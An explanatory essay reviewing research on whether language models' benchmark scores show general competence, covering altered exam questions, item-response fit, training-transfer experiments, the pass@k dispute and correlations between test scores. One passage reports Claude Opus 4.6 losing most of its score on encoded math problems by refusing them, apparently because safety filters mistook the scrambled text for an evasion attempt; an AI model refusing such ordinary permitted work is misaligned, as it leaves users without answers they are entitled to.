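In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". In one question this replaced "Reassurance", so a model had to reject every other option to answer correctly. A clinician checked the altered questions, and the team kept the 68 for which the new option was correct.

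The team asked six models to reason step by step. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 correct answers to 57 (8.8 percentage points), o3-mini from 65 to 54 (16.2 points), and Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29 (38.2 points). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each lost between 26 and 37 points. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the only two models trained to reason at length, lost the least, though o3-mini's errors still rose from three to 14.

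Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that really reasoned would score the same on both versions because the medicine is the same, but the altered version is a different task. A student who half remembers the right treatment can recognise it in a list, or choose it because it looks better than the alternatives. If the right treatment isn't listed, the student has to know that every treatment listed is wrong. Medical students would probably lose some points too, but none took the test, so we don't know how many.

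But the change of format can't fully explain the drop in scores, because all six models answered the same questions and Llama-3.3-70B lost more than four times as many points as DeepSeek-R1. Llama's original score must have depended much more on seeing the right answer in the list.

### Easy and hard questions

A model's pattern of mistakes also gives clues to how it answers questions. A person who can solve hard questions rarely misses easy ones. In the item response formula with a = 1, someone with an even chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 2 has only a 2% chance of missing one of difficulty −2. School grades rely on this order, because we expect a high school student to be able to do nearly everything that an elementary school student can.

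Lei, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *GAOKAO-Eval*, looked for the same order in models' answers to China's college entrance exam, the Gaokao. They tested models released before the June 2024 exam, including GPT-4o and several Chinese models. The questions can't have leaked to these models, because the exam's writers work in isolation for two months. Fifty-four experienced teachers marked the written answers without knowing that a model had produced them.

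The models scored about as well on the last questions of a paper as on the first, although the last ones are harder for people. Their scores also varied widely between questions of similar difficulty. Lei and colleagues fitted the item response formula with a = 1 to the results and measured the fit with

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the curve) / (sum of squared differences from the average score)

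A perfect fit gives 1, a curve that predicts no better than the average score gives 0, and a worse curve gives a negative number. The Gaokao results gave about −0.2.

An invented example shows what such a misfit looks like. Two takers answer many questions at each of five difficulty levels, and both average 50%, so the formula gives both an ability of θ = 0:

| Difficulty b | Predicted score | Taker A | Taker B |
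|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 88% | 85% | 80% |
| −1 | 73% | 75% | 20% |
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 90% |
| 1 | 27% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 12% | 15% | 50% |

R² is 0.98 for taker A and −0.24 for taker B. An employer who knew only that A had scored 50% could guess fairly well which tasks to give A, but the same score would be almost no help in choosing tasks for B.

Real exams can't produce a fit as good as A's, because luck affects every answer. If each taker answered only one question per level, marked right or wrong, even someone who followed the formula exactly would have an R² of only about 0.32. The Gaokao result is still well below that. But Lei and colleagues compared the models with a theoretical curve, not with real students' answers to the same questions. They also had people and language models judge how difficult each question was, instead of counting how many students got it right. Errors in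 these ratings would make the fit worse for any taker.

A poor fit could mean that the models had no stable ability, or that the questions that were hard for them differed from those that were hard for people. Lei and colleagues found a little support for the second possibility. When they replaced the difficulty ratings with the number of tokens that OpenAI's o1 used to reason about each question, R² rose to 0.10, which still left about 90% of the variation unexplained.

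Early tests on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, gave a similar result. Fodor (2025) notes in *Line Goes Up?* that experts did twice as well as non-experts on the easier questions and four times as well on the most difficult ones, while language models scored about the same on both groups of questions. Fodor takes this as a sign that the models may rely on superficial shortcuts. There could also be a simpler explanation. The questions that best separate experts from non-experts need specialist knowledge, and they may be no harder than the others for a model trained on the specialist literature.

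Some later models do score lower on questions that people find harder. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, tested on 793 questions from Japan's national medical exam, got 98.4% of the easy questions right, 97.3% of the moderate ones and 93.2% of the difficult ones. Its error rate was about four times as high on difficult questions as on easy ones. This was a different exam from the Gaokao, so better models may not be the only reason for the difference from the earlier results.

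### Fodor's case against general competence

Fodor uses altered questions, difficulty order and other evidence to argue that high benchmark scores don't show general competence. He starts from the familiar objections that developers aim for high scores and that a machine may pass a test without the abilities a person would need. He adds that models often fail when someone rewords a question, reorders the options or adds irrelevant information, and that a system that had learned the structure of the problem wouldn't fail this way. He concludes that these failures show that models lack general competence in many tasks involving language and reasoning.

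The best evidence that a model can score well without learning a problem's structure comes from an experiment with BERT, an early language model. Researchers trained it on logic problems, and it did almost perfectly on new problems generated by the same procedure. When they generated the same kind of problems with a different procedure, its score fell close to chance on the harder ones, although people couldn't see any overall difference between the two sets. BERT had learned statistical quirks of the first procedure, so its high score was misleading even though none of the test questions had leaked.

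Fodor also doubted that models trained to reason at length would be much better. He thought they would copy and combine steps from their training data without learning why the steps work, although he acknowledged that the models were too new to evaluate properly.

Fodor's objections to benchmarks are sound, but he concludes too much from the models' failures, some of which come from badly written questions. In one of Apple's altered problems, ten sourdough loaves cost $9 each and ten muffins cost $3 each. The solver must find how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The official answer is $90 − $30 = $60, with the donation ignored. o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $63 − $24 = $39. A careful person might also leave them out, because the word "if" makes the donation sound like part of the question.

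Other mistakes are harder to excuse. In one question, Liam buys school supplies that cost $291 at today's prices. Prices were 10% lower last year, and the model has to work out what he should pay now. o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90 instead of $291. Without a count of the ambiguous questions, we can't tell how many of its lost points were real mistakes.

Fodor's argument is also incomplete without a human baseline. People make systematic mistakes on logic puzzles, so such mistakes alone don't rule out general competence. Mirzadeh and colleagues say that changing names wouldn't affect a grade school student who understood the mathematics, but they report no student scores to support this.

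The medical test mARC-QA, whose questions are designed to catch out fixed patterns of reasoning, shows why it matters to compare models with people. According to *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, got 52% right, far below its results on ordinary medical exams. Five physicians averaged only 66%. The doctors did significantly better, so the test did find a weakness in the models, but a 14-point gap is a much smaller weakness than the 52% score alone suggests.

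The claim that models only combine familiar steps is also a weaker criticism than it sounds, because mathematicians' proofs mostly do the same. The difficulty lies in finding the right combination, and the proof about gaps between primes that OpenAI announced in September 2026 required one that nobody had found before. Fodor would need to explain which problems this method can't solve. His narrower conclusion, that a benchmark score alone doesn't establish general competence, is well supported without this claim.

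### What 2026 models still lose

Experiments from 2026 show which kinds of change to a question still cause trouble. Their changes differ from the one in the kiwi problem, so we can't infer from them how current models would do on it.

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues rewrote AIME problems in 13 ways that preserved all the information, such as reversing the order of the words or writing the text up and down the columns of a grid. The prompt explained how to recover the original for every change except one, which was self-explanatory. GPT-5.4 lost only 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Smaller open models did far worse. Nvidia's Nemotron-7B lost 53%, and some open models got nothing right on the hardest encodings.

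Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules. Refusals are a problem for users but aren't evidence of poor mathematical reasoning. The problems date from 2024 and 2025, so a model that decoded one might then have reproduced a memorized solution. The results therefore show that the best models no longer depend on familiar formatting, but not that they can solve unfamiliar problems.

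Irrelevant information still causes larger drops in accuracy. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, wrote 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems and made a second version of each by adding a passage, typically 37 words long, that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. Thirty-eight models answered every version five times. The passage lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points, and every model did worse with it except Claude Sonnet 4, which gained 0.2 points.

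Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points but didn't make the irrelevant passage any less harmful. Akimitsu concludes that reasoning ability "confers no protection", because the 17 models that reason by default lost 11.4 points and the five without a reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference small enough to be chance. Models with a reasoning mode still gave more correct answers with the passage than models without one gave when the passage was absent.

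Percentage points are a poor way to compare these losses with those from 2024, because the economics problems are much harder. The item response formula allows a rough conversion. If a model's score falls from p to q, the change has the same effect as raising the difficulty b by

ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q))

where ln is the natural logarithm and a = 1. For the 2024 models, the starting score is the one with new names and numbers, so that the conversion covers only the irrelevant clause.

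| Test and models | Without the irrelevant text | With it | Loss in points | Equivalent rise in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School problems (2024): Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% | 62.7 | 2.9 |
| School problems (2024): GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% | 31.8 | 2.4 |
| School problems (2024): o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% | 15.3 | 1.3 |
| Economics (2026): models that reason by default | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 | 0.5 |
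| Economics (2026): models with no reasoning mode | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 | 0.6 |

In these units, the irrelevant text lowered performance less than half as much in the economics experiment as it did for o1-preview. The economics figures are too low, because the conversion treats all the questions in a test as equally difficult. Some of the economics problems were almost trivial for the models, and others were nearly impossible. The irrelevant passages may also have been easier to ignore than Apple's. The models without a reasoning mode lost equally little, which suggests that the difference between the tests matters at least as much as progress in the models.

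The economics results are still a warning against judging a model's answer by its explanation. When Akimitsu asked for explanations, adding the irrelevant passage lowered the share of correct answers from 62% to 49%, but the final answer followed from the stated reasoning in 85% of responses, compared with 86% without the passage. The models mostly gave a coherent solution to the wrong problem, and a reader could find the error only by checking the economics.

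This failure counts against the strongest form of the general reading, which holds that a model that can solve a problem should also recognise which facts are relevant to it. But the general reading allows models to lose as many points as able people would. Akimitsu's experiment tested only models, so it can't show whether an 11-point loss is unusual by human standards. Giving economics students the same 60 problems with and without the irrelevant passages could settle this.

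## Training experiments on transfer between subjects

Tests with altered questions use finished models, and outsiders rarely know what those models were trained on. Training experiments remove much of this uncertainty. Researchers train copies of one model differently, then test them all on subjects outside the training to see whether improving ability in one subject also improves ability in others.

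Most of these experiments start from a base model, which has been pre-trained but not yet trained as an assistant. There are two main ways to train it further. Imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, raises the probability of every token in a set of worked answers, so the model learns their style as well as their method. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts, and a program usually grades only their final answers.

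A popular form of reinforcement learning, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times and gives each attempt the value

A = (r − m) / s

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and m and s are the average and standard deviation of r over the group. If four of 16 attempts are right, m is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The algorithm makes attempts with positive values more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, they all have the same value and the model learns nothing from that problem. It can only build directly on solutions that it already finds occasionally.

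### The same practice for old and new models

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, imitated exam-style practice to find out how much of newer models' lead came from it. They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) on MMLU and GSM8k. They split the models at November 2023 because from about then developers reported adding exam-style material to pre-training. Among models trained with the same amount of computing power, the newer ones scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 on GSM8k.

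They suspected practice on questions of the same kind, which they call training on the test task. Developers can do this unintentionally by choosing the mix of training text that gives the best benchmark scores.

Nobody can remove practice from a finished model, so the team gave every model the same large amount of it. The models practiced on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 worked mathematics problems for GSM8k. The older models gained far more than the newer ones, and the gap between them shrank to about half a point on each test, too little to distinguish from zero. In a separate comparison, the team gave the practice only to copies of the older models. These copies scored 9 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8k, gains slightly larger than the newer models' lead over the originals.

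The newer models' lead on MMLU came mostly from handling the format better. The usual prompt lists four options and the model picks a letter. Researchers can instead leave out the list, measure the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the question, and take the most probable one as its answer. With this method, the newer models' lead fell from 7 points to under one. They had no significant lead on HellaSwag or on ARC, a set of school science questions unrelated to Chollet's puzzles, until the team rewrote the questions in MMLU's format. The newer models then led by 11 to 12 points.

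The GSM8k result is harder to interpret, because 600,000 worked problems can teach a model both mathematics and exam technique. The experiment shows that practice could account for the newer models' lead, but practice can also build real skill, as it does for some coached students.

Equal practice didn't remove every difference. On MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the newer models' lead fell from 3.6 points to 2.4, and on the hardest questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, it fell from 1.6 to 1.3. Both leads remained statistically significant. But MMLU Pro has ten options per question, while most of the practice questions had four. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cut each MMLU Pro question to four options, the lead after practice was 1.6 points and no longer significant.

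Models trained with more computing power still did better after all the models had practised. Among the older models, computing power explained 63% of the variation in MMLU scores before practice and 95% after 64,000 practice questions. Practice can therefore explain why one model beats another trained with as much computing power, but not the whole rise in scores from small models to large ones.

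### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested transfer directly in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy to imitate a larger model's solutions, keeping only those with correct answers. They trained the other with reinforcement learning, using only the final answers as a guide.

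| Test | Base model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| CoQA (conversation about a passage) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |
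| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7% | 38.2% | 74.0% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| HaluEval (spotting made-up content) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised every score. The gain was 15 points on science questions and 11 on programming, but less than 3 on healthcare exams and less than 1 on following instructions. Training by imitation raised mathematics scores almost as much but lowered scores on six of the other eight tests.

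The planning result is less impressive than it looks. A score of 10.7% on a multiple-choice test is probably below what guessing would give, so the base model must often have failed to answer in the expected form. On the other three reasoning tests (science, programming and healthcare), the average score rose from 36.6% to 46.2% with reinforcement learning, but only to 37.5% with imitation. Failures to answer in the expected form probably also explain some of the losses, such as the score of 2.3% on judging whether content was made up, where guessing should give about 50%.

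Imitation also changed the model much more than reinforcement learning did. Huan and colleagues compared each copy's choice of tokens with the base model's preferences on one word puzzle and found 390 shifted tokens after imitation and 15 after reinforcement learning. In the imitation copy's response to a request for a resignation email, the shifted tokens included "Hmm", "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are better suited to working through a mathematics problem.

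The comparison wasn't quite even, because the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was 50 times as high for imitation. Imitation at a lower rate might have done less damage. But Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern in a wider set of models, some of which were trained on other subjects as well as mathematics. All nine models trained by imitation got worse overall at tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions, while five of the six trained by reinforcement learning improved.

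Neither the narrow reading nor a strict piecemeal reading predicts that practice on mathematics problems will improve programming by 11 points. The general reading does, but it doesn't explain why healthcare exams gained so little. Some of the transfer may also have occurred because the base model could already solve many of these problems, and the training taught it to work through a question and give its answer in the right form.

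### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate new ability from more reliable use of old ability. They relied on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In practice, researchers make n attempts, count the c that succeed, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k includes a success:

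pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

An invented test with two problems shows how pass@1 and pass@100 can move in opposite directions:

| | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@100 before | Pass@100 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 30% | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Problem B | 4% | 1% | 98% | 63% |
| Average | 17% | 46% | 99% | 82% |

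Training made this model far better on a single attempt. But pass@100 could hardly improve on problem A, because even before training the model solved it at least once in almost every set of 100 attempts. On problem B, pass@100 fell because the model produced the right solution less often after training.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models with up to 32 billion parameters, in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. In one experiment, they trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection:

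| Training steps | Pass@1, practised problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The paper concluded that reinforcement learning mostly helps a model find solutions it could already produce, but makes it less likely to find some others. Training a model to imitate a stronger one raised pass@k at every k, because the stronger model's solutions contained methods new to the weaker one.

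The table also shows, more importantly for exam scores, that most of the improvement later in training was limited to the practised problems, even though the new ones were of the same kind. In the first 150 steps, scores on both sets rose by about the same amount. Over the next 300, the score on practised problems rose by 16 points and the score on new ones by only 3.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replied that pass@k rewards lucky answers. On the AIME contest, for example, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once.

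Yue and colleagues had anticipated this and checked some solutions by hand. Of the 25 hardest GSM8k questions that the base model solved, 24 had at least one solution with correct reasoning. But one of the two AIME solutions they print as examples of correct reasoning contains two errors. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model should have subtracted 905 from 2,024, but it subtracted 805 from 1,924. The errors cancel, so it reached the right answer, 73.

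Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct, with another language model judging the reasoning. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model did better after reinforcement learning at every number of attempts per problem up to 1,024. They also proved that GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, favours correct reasoning on average even though it checks only answers. The proof assumes that correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does, which is a safe assumption for most problems.

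This weakens the claim that reinforcement learning narrows what a model can do, but doesn't refute it. The judge can make mistakes, and a few among 1,024 attempts could change the result. Guessing can't explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests. The proof also doesn't show that a model learns new methods, because if a model never reasons correctly about a problem, there is no correct reasoning for training to favour.

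### Gains that pass@k hides

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a survey from February 2026, still called the dispute "unresolved". Later experiments explain part of the disagreement. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. Some problems that the model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, mostly early in training, but more problems stopped being solvable as training continued, so the total number of solvable problems fell. When the algorithm updated the model only on problems it almost never solved, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's. A fall in pass@256 therefore doesn't prove that the model learned nothing new.

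*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found the same two phases in a model with a trillion parameters, about 30 times as many as the largest model Yue and colleagues tested. Pass@1024 rose, then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. The trillion-parameter model also learned faster and reached higher scores than a version with 104 billion parameters. All the tests were in mathematics, so the experiment can't show whether transfer also grows with size.

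Some of the evidence on the other side is weak. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls its result "decisive", but the result is a fall in pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633, which is consistent with the model solving 19 problems instead of 20 on a 30-problem test.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that a short period of training mainly taught a model to format its answers. Another 2,000 steps then raised its accuracy from 30% to 41%. With enough attempts, however, the base model could solve every problem that training had fixed. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes long training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. The model became very accurate on the easier puzzles but often made no meaningful progress on the harder kinds.

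### Uneven transfer in 2026

Newer experiments confirm that training on one subject helps some subjects much more than others. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a separate model on each of four subjects and tested it on the other three. The guaranteed minimum accuracy rose in nine of the 12 combinations. Training on mathematics was the most useful, and added 25.9 points on general reasoning. Mathematics was also the hardest subject to improve by training on other subjects, and training on SQL, a language for searching databases, lowered it by 4 points.

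If reasoning were one ability that any good practice strengthened, training on one subject should help another about as much as the reverse. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) also found large differences in how much training on one subject helps with others, and proposed a training schedule that favours the subjects that help most.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that small models that practised on ordinary chat requests, with another model scoring their replies, improved at mathematics and programming almost as much as models that had practised mathematics. Since chatting is unlikely to teach mathematics, both kinds of practice probably brought out skills from pre-training, which would also explain some of the transfer that Huan and colleagues found. Practice on problems with checkable answers helped much less with open-ended requests, however varied the problems were.

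Training a model to use tools gives a clearer case of learning that stayed in one area. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, taught a model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. They gave the model 64 attempts at each of 100 questions of each type and counted those it solved at least once:

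| Questions | Base model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two searches in sequence | 77 | 73 | 81 |

Zhai and colleagues offer weak evidence for their conclusion that reinforcement learning taught the model new abilities. On questions requiring sequential searches, the model gained five and lost one. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen about 22% of the time. On mathematics, which it hadn't practised, it gained three and lost three, so a few questions switch between solvable and unsolvable even without practice. The evidence that the two training methods differ is stronger. The model could solve nine sequential questions only after reinforcement learning and one only after imitation, and a split at least that uneven would happen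 by chance about 2% of the time. The unchanged mathematics total fits the view that models learn skills separately, at least when they practise on 200 questions about looking things up.

### Improvement piece by piece

Accounts of how developers work also support the view that models improve piecemeal. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng writes that to improve a model in a niche of healthcare or finance, researchers find or generate a lot of text about that niche, then clean and rephrase it. To teach a model to use a web browser, they build many simulated environments where it practises a narrow set of tasks. Ng adds that people learn a far wider range of tasks from much less practice.

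Sutskever similarly described teams that keep adding new practice problems. Neither description is a company's record of its own training, and neither measures transfer. A company might pay to train a model on accounting problems because skill in mathematics doesn't help with accounting, or because it helps only a little and customers want better performance. Ng expects progress to come both from piecemeal work and from models' limited ability to generalise.

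The experiments fit this mixed account better than a strict version of any single reading. Training on one subject often improves performance in others, especially related ones, but the gains are too uneven for a developer to train a model only on mathematics and expect it to be good at accounting.

### From small open models to the leading ones

Most of these experiments used models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters and trained them briefly. Huan and colleagues' reinforcement learning, for example, lasted 140 steps. The leading companies have far more computing power and train their models on many subjects at once, but they don't publish experiments that leave one subject out. The direction of transfer, such as from mathematics to programming, is more likely to hold for their models than the size of the effect in points.

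Transfer could be greater in a leading model than in a small one, because a larger model has more knowledge from pre-training for new practice to build on. But it could also be smaller, because some of the gains in small models came from learning to answer in the right form, which a finished assistant already does. Outside researchers also have few public environments to work with. Partly for this reason, *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) trains agents in one environment at a time and tests them in the rest, which can't show what happens when a model practises in hundreds. A test of transfer also has to rule out overlap between the practice tasks and the supposedly unrelated test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checked for this by comparing 1,535 practice tasks with 3,251 test questions, including the mathematics questions in GSM8k and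 AIME.

The pass@k dispute may matter less for the leading models than it seems to. Errors add up over a long task, as Douglas and Bricken argued, so reliability and ability are hard to separate in long tasks. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a million attempts (0.5^20). If training raises the chance for each step to 95%, it will succeed 36% of the time. By the strictest definition the model has learned nothing new, because it could already do every step, but it can now finish a proof that it would practically never have finished before.

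## Correlations between test scores across models

Few people outside the leading companies can run training experiments on those companies' models, but anyone can compare the models' published scores. If the models that do best in mathematics also do best in law and programming, one ability may explain all three results. Psychologists have made this argument about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on very different ones.

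### From a table of correlations to one component

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow each other. It runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. A correlation matrix is a table of the correlations between every pair of tests. When people take a wide range of mental tests, the correlations between their scores average about 0.45 to 0.50. Nearly all are positive, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold.

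Principal component analysis condenses such a table. It first rescales each test to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so K tests have a total variance of K. Then it finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most across takers, among sums whose squared weights add up to 1. This sum is the first component. The second component is the sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

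The first component's share of the variance is easy to calculate if every pair of tests has the same positive correlation r. Each test then gets the same weight, 1/√K. The variance of the sum includes K variances of 1 and K(K − 1) covariances of r, which gives

(1/K) × [K + K(K − 1)r] = 1 + (K − 1)r

Dividing by the total variance gives the share:

share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

With four tests, a correlation of 0.90 gives a share of about 92%, and a correlation of 0.73 gives 80%. Four unrelated tests would still give 25%. The share also depends on the number of tests. At a correlation of 0.73, it falls from 80% with four tests to 75% with twelve, so shares from studies with different numbers of tests aren't directly comparable.

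### A general factor in 591 models

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for Spearman's pattern in models. The final version of their paper uses scores for 3,862 models, which they downloaded in March 2024 from Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models. Many of the models were near copies of each other, so Ilić and Gignac removed those with nearly identical scores, then those of the same size with similar names, and kept 591.

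All 66 correlations between the 12 tests were positive, with an average of 0.73. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people. The 65.6% is lower than the 75% that the formula above gives for 12 tests because Ilić and Gignac used factor analysis, which excludes variation specific to a single test. They also needed a second, weaker factor for reading and specialist knowledge. They had expected four such factors, but that model produced negative variances, which are impossible.

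Test scores may correlate more strongly among models than among people partly because models' scores contain less noise. The models' tests had a median reliability of 0.97, where 1 means no random error, while Ilić and Gignac think 0.75 to 0.80 is realistic for human tests. Random error lowers correlations, and when two tests are equally reliable, dividing their correlation by that reliability corrects for this. The correction raises a human correlation of 0.50 to 0.67 at a reliability of 0.75, and the models' 0.73 to 0.75, so noise could explain most of the difference.

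The tests also covered a narrower range of abilities than human intelligence tests do. None measured spatial ability, short-term memory or processing speed, and nine of the 12 scores came from MMLU. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that much of newer models' lead on MMLU came from handling its format better. Some of the general factor may likewise be skill at answering four-option multiple-choice questions.

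The individual correlations support this suspicion. Scores on completing descriptions of everyday scenes correlated at 0.85 with scores on questions about law, ethics and philosophy. The lowest correlation, 0.35, was between two sets of elementary mathematics questions from MMLU. If the factor measured reasoning, we'd expect the two mathematics sets to correlate at least as strongly as the first pair. But the models averaged only 32% on these mathematics questions, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so many models probably had too little skill to measure.

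Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" to avoid claiming that it is intelligence. Gignac had argued earlier that a test of intelligence has to be new to the taker, and that models trained on so much text may show achievement instead, as a well-prepared student does. Ilić and Gignac add that models often fail to transfer what they have learned to other contexts and make mistakes that less able people avoid. They leave open whether the factor measures intelligence or achievement. Correlations can't show which, because students who had all studied every subject, but some for longer than others, would also produce a strong general factor.

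### Krakauer's rise and fall

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) asked whether the pattern changes as models do. He collected scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Nineteen had scores on all five of his main tests: MMLU, GSM8k (word problems), MATH (competition problems), GPQA Diamond (science questions) and HumanEval (programming). The first component accounted for 90% of the variance.

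He then divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis in each period with four tests, leaving out GPQA:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer thinks the correlations peaked because all the developers were building larger models and training them on more data in 2023 and early 2024, which improved the models at everything. He thinks the correlations later fell because developers specialised, with some training models to reason at length and others concentrating on code, so their models began to improve at different things.

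The 64% figure is weak evidence for this account because it comes from only four models. Scores for four models can have at most three components, so the first would account for at least a third of the variance even if the tests were unrelated. Krakauer couldn't apply his significance test to this group. The test shuffles each column of scores 10,000 times and keeps a component only if it is larger than 95% of those from the shuffled data. In every group with enough models for the test, only the first component passed.

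The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, compares a group of eight models with a group of seven. For a single pair of tests, a correlation of 0.90 among eight models has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.53 to 0.98, which includes 0.73. Average scores on the five-test set also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. When most models score near the top of a test, the differences between them are small and chance accounts for more of those differences, so correlations can fall even if the underlying abilities are as closely linked as before.

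Krakauer also looked for specialisation by subtracting the first component from the scores of the 19 models. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as a trade-off in which models gain one skill at the expense of another.

But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. The five tests had nearly equal weights, so what remains of each model's five scores has to add up to about zero. A model that is above its expected level on one test must be below it on others. If the remainders all vary by the same amount, their average correlation is

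−1 / (K − 1) = −1 / 4 = −0.25

which is almost exactly what Krakauer found. The average is therefore no evidence of a trade-off. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. MATH and GPQA still correlated at 0.59, and GSM8k and HumanEval at 0.53, which suggests a modest difference between models that are good at hard problems and models that are good at routine ones.

### A wider set of tests

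Studies with more tests also find a large common component in the scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), for example, reports a single factor that explains 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. Epoch AI, which runs a public collection of benchmark results, has looked at a more varied set.

Epoch AI used rank correlations, which compare the order of the models on two tests and ignore the size of the gaps between their scores. Across 17 benchmarks, the median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. If practice helped only with similar questions, the correlation should be much lower for pairs in different categories. The result therefore counts against that view, although many of these pairs had only a few models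 in common.

In a separate analysis of benchmarks from 2023 or later, Epoch AI found that the first component accounted for about half the variance. All the benchmarks had positive weights, and those with large weights included science questions, programming, competition mathematics and games. Half is much less than Krakauer's 90%, but Epoch used more tests, and they were more varied. Epoch's figure may also be a little too high, because most models hadn't taken every test. Epoch filled each gap using the scores of the five most similar models, which could make the models' results look more uniform than they are.

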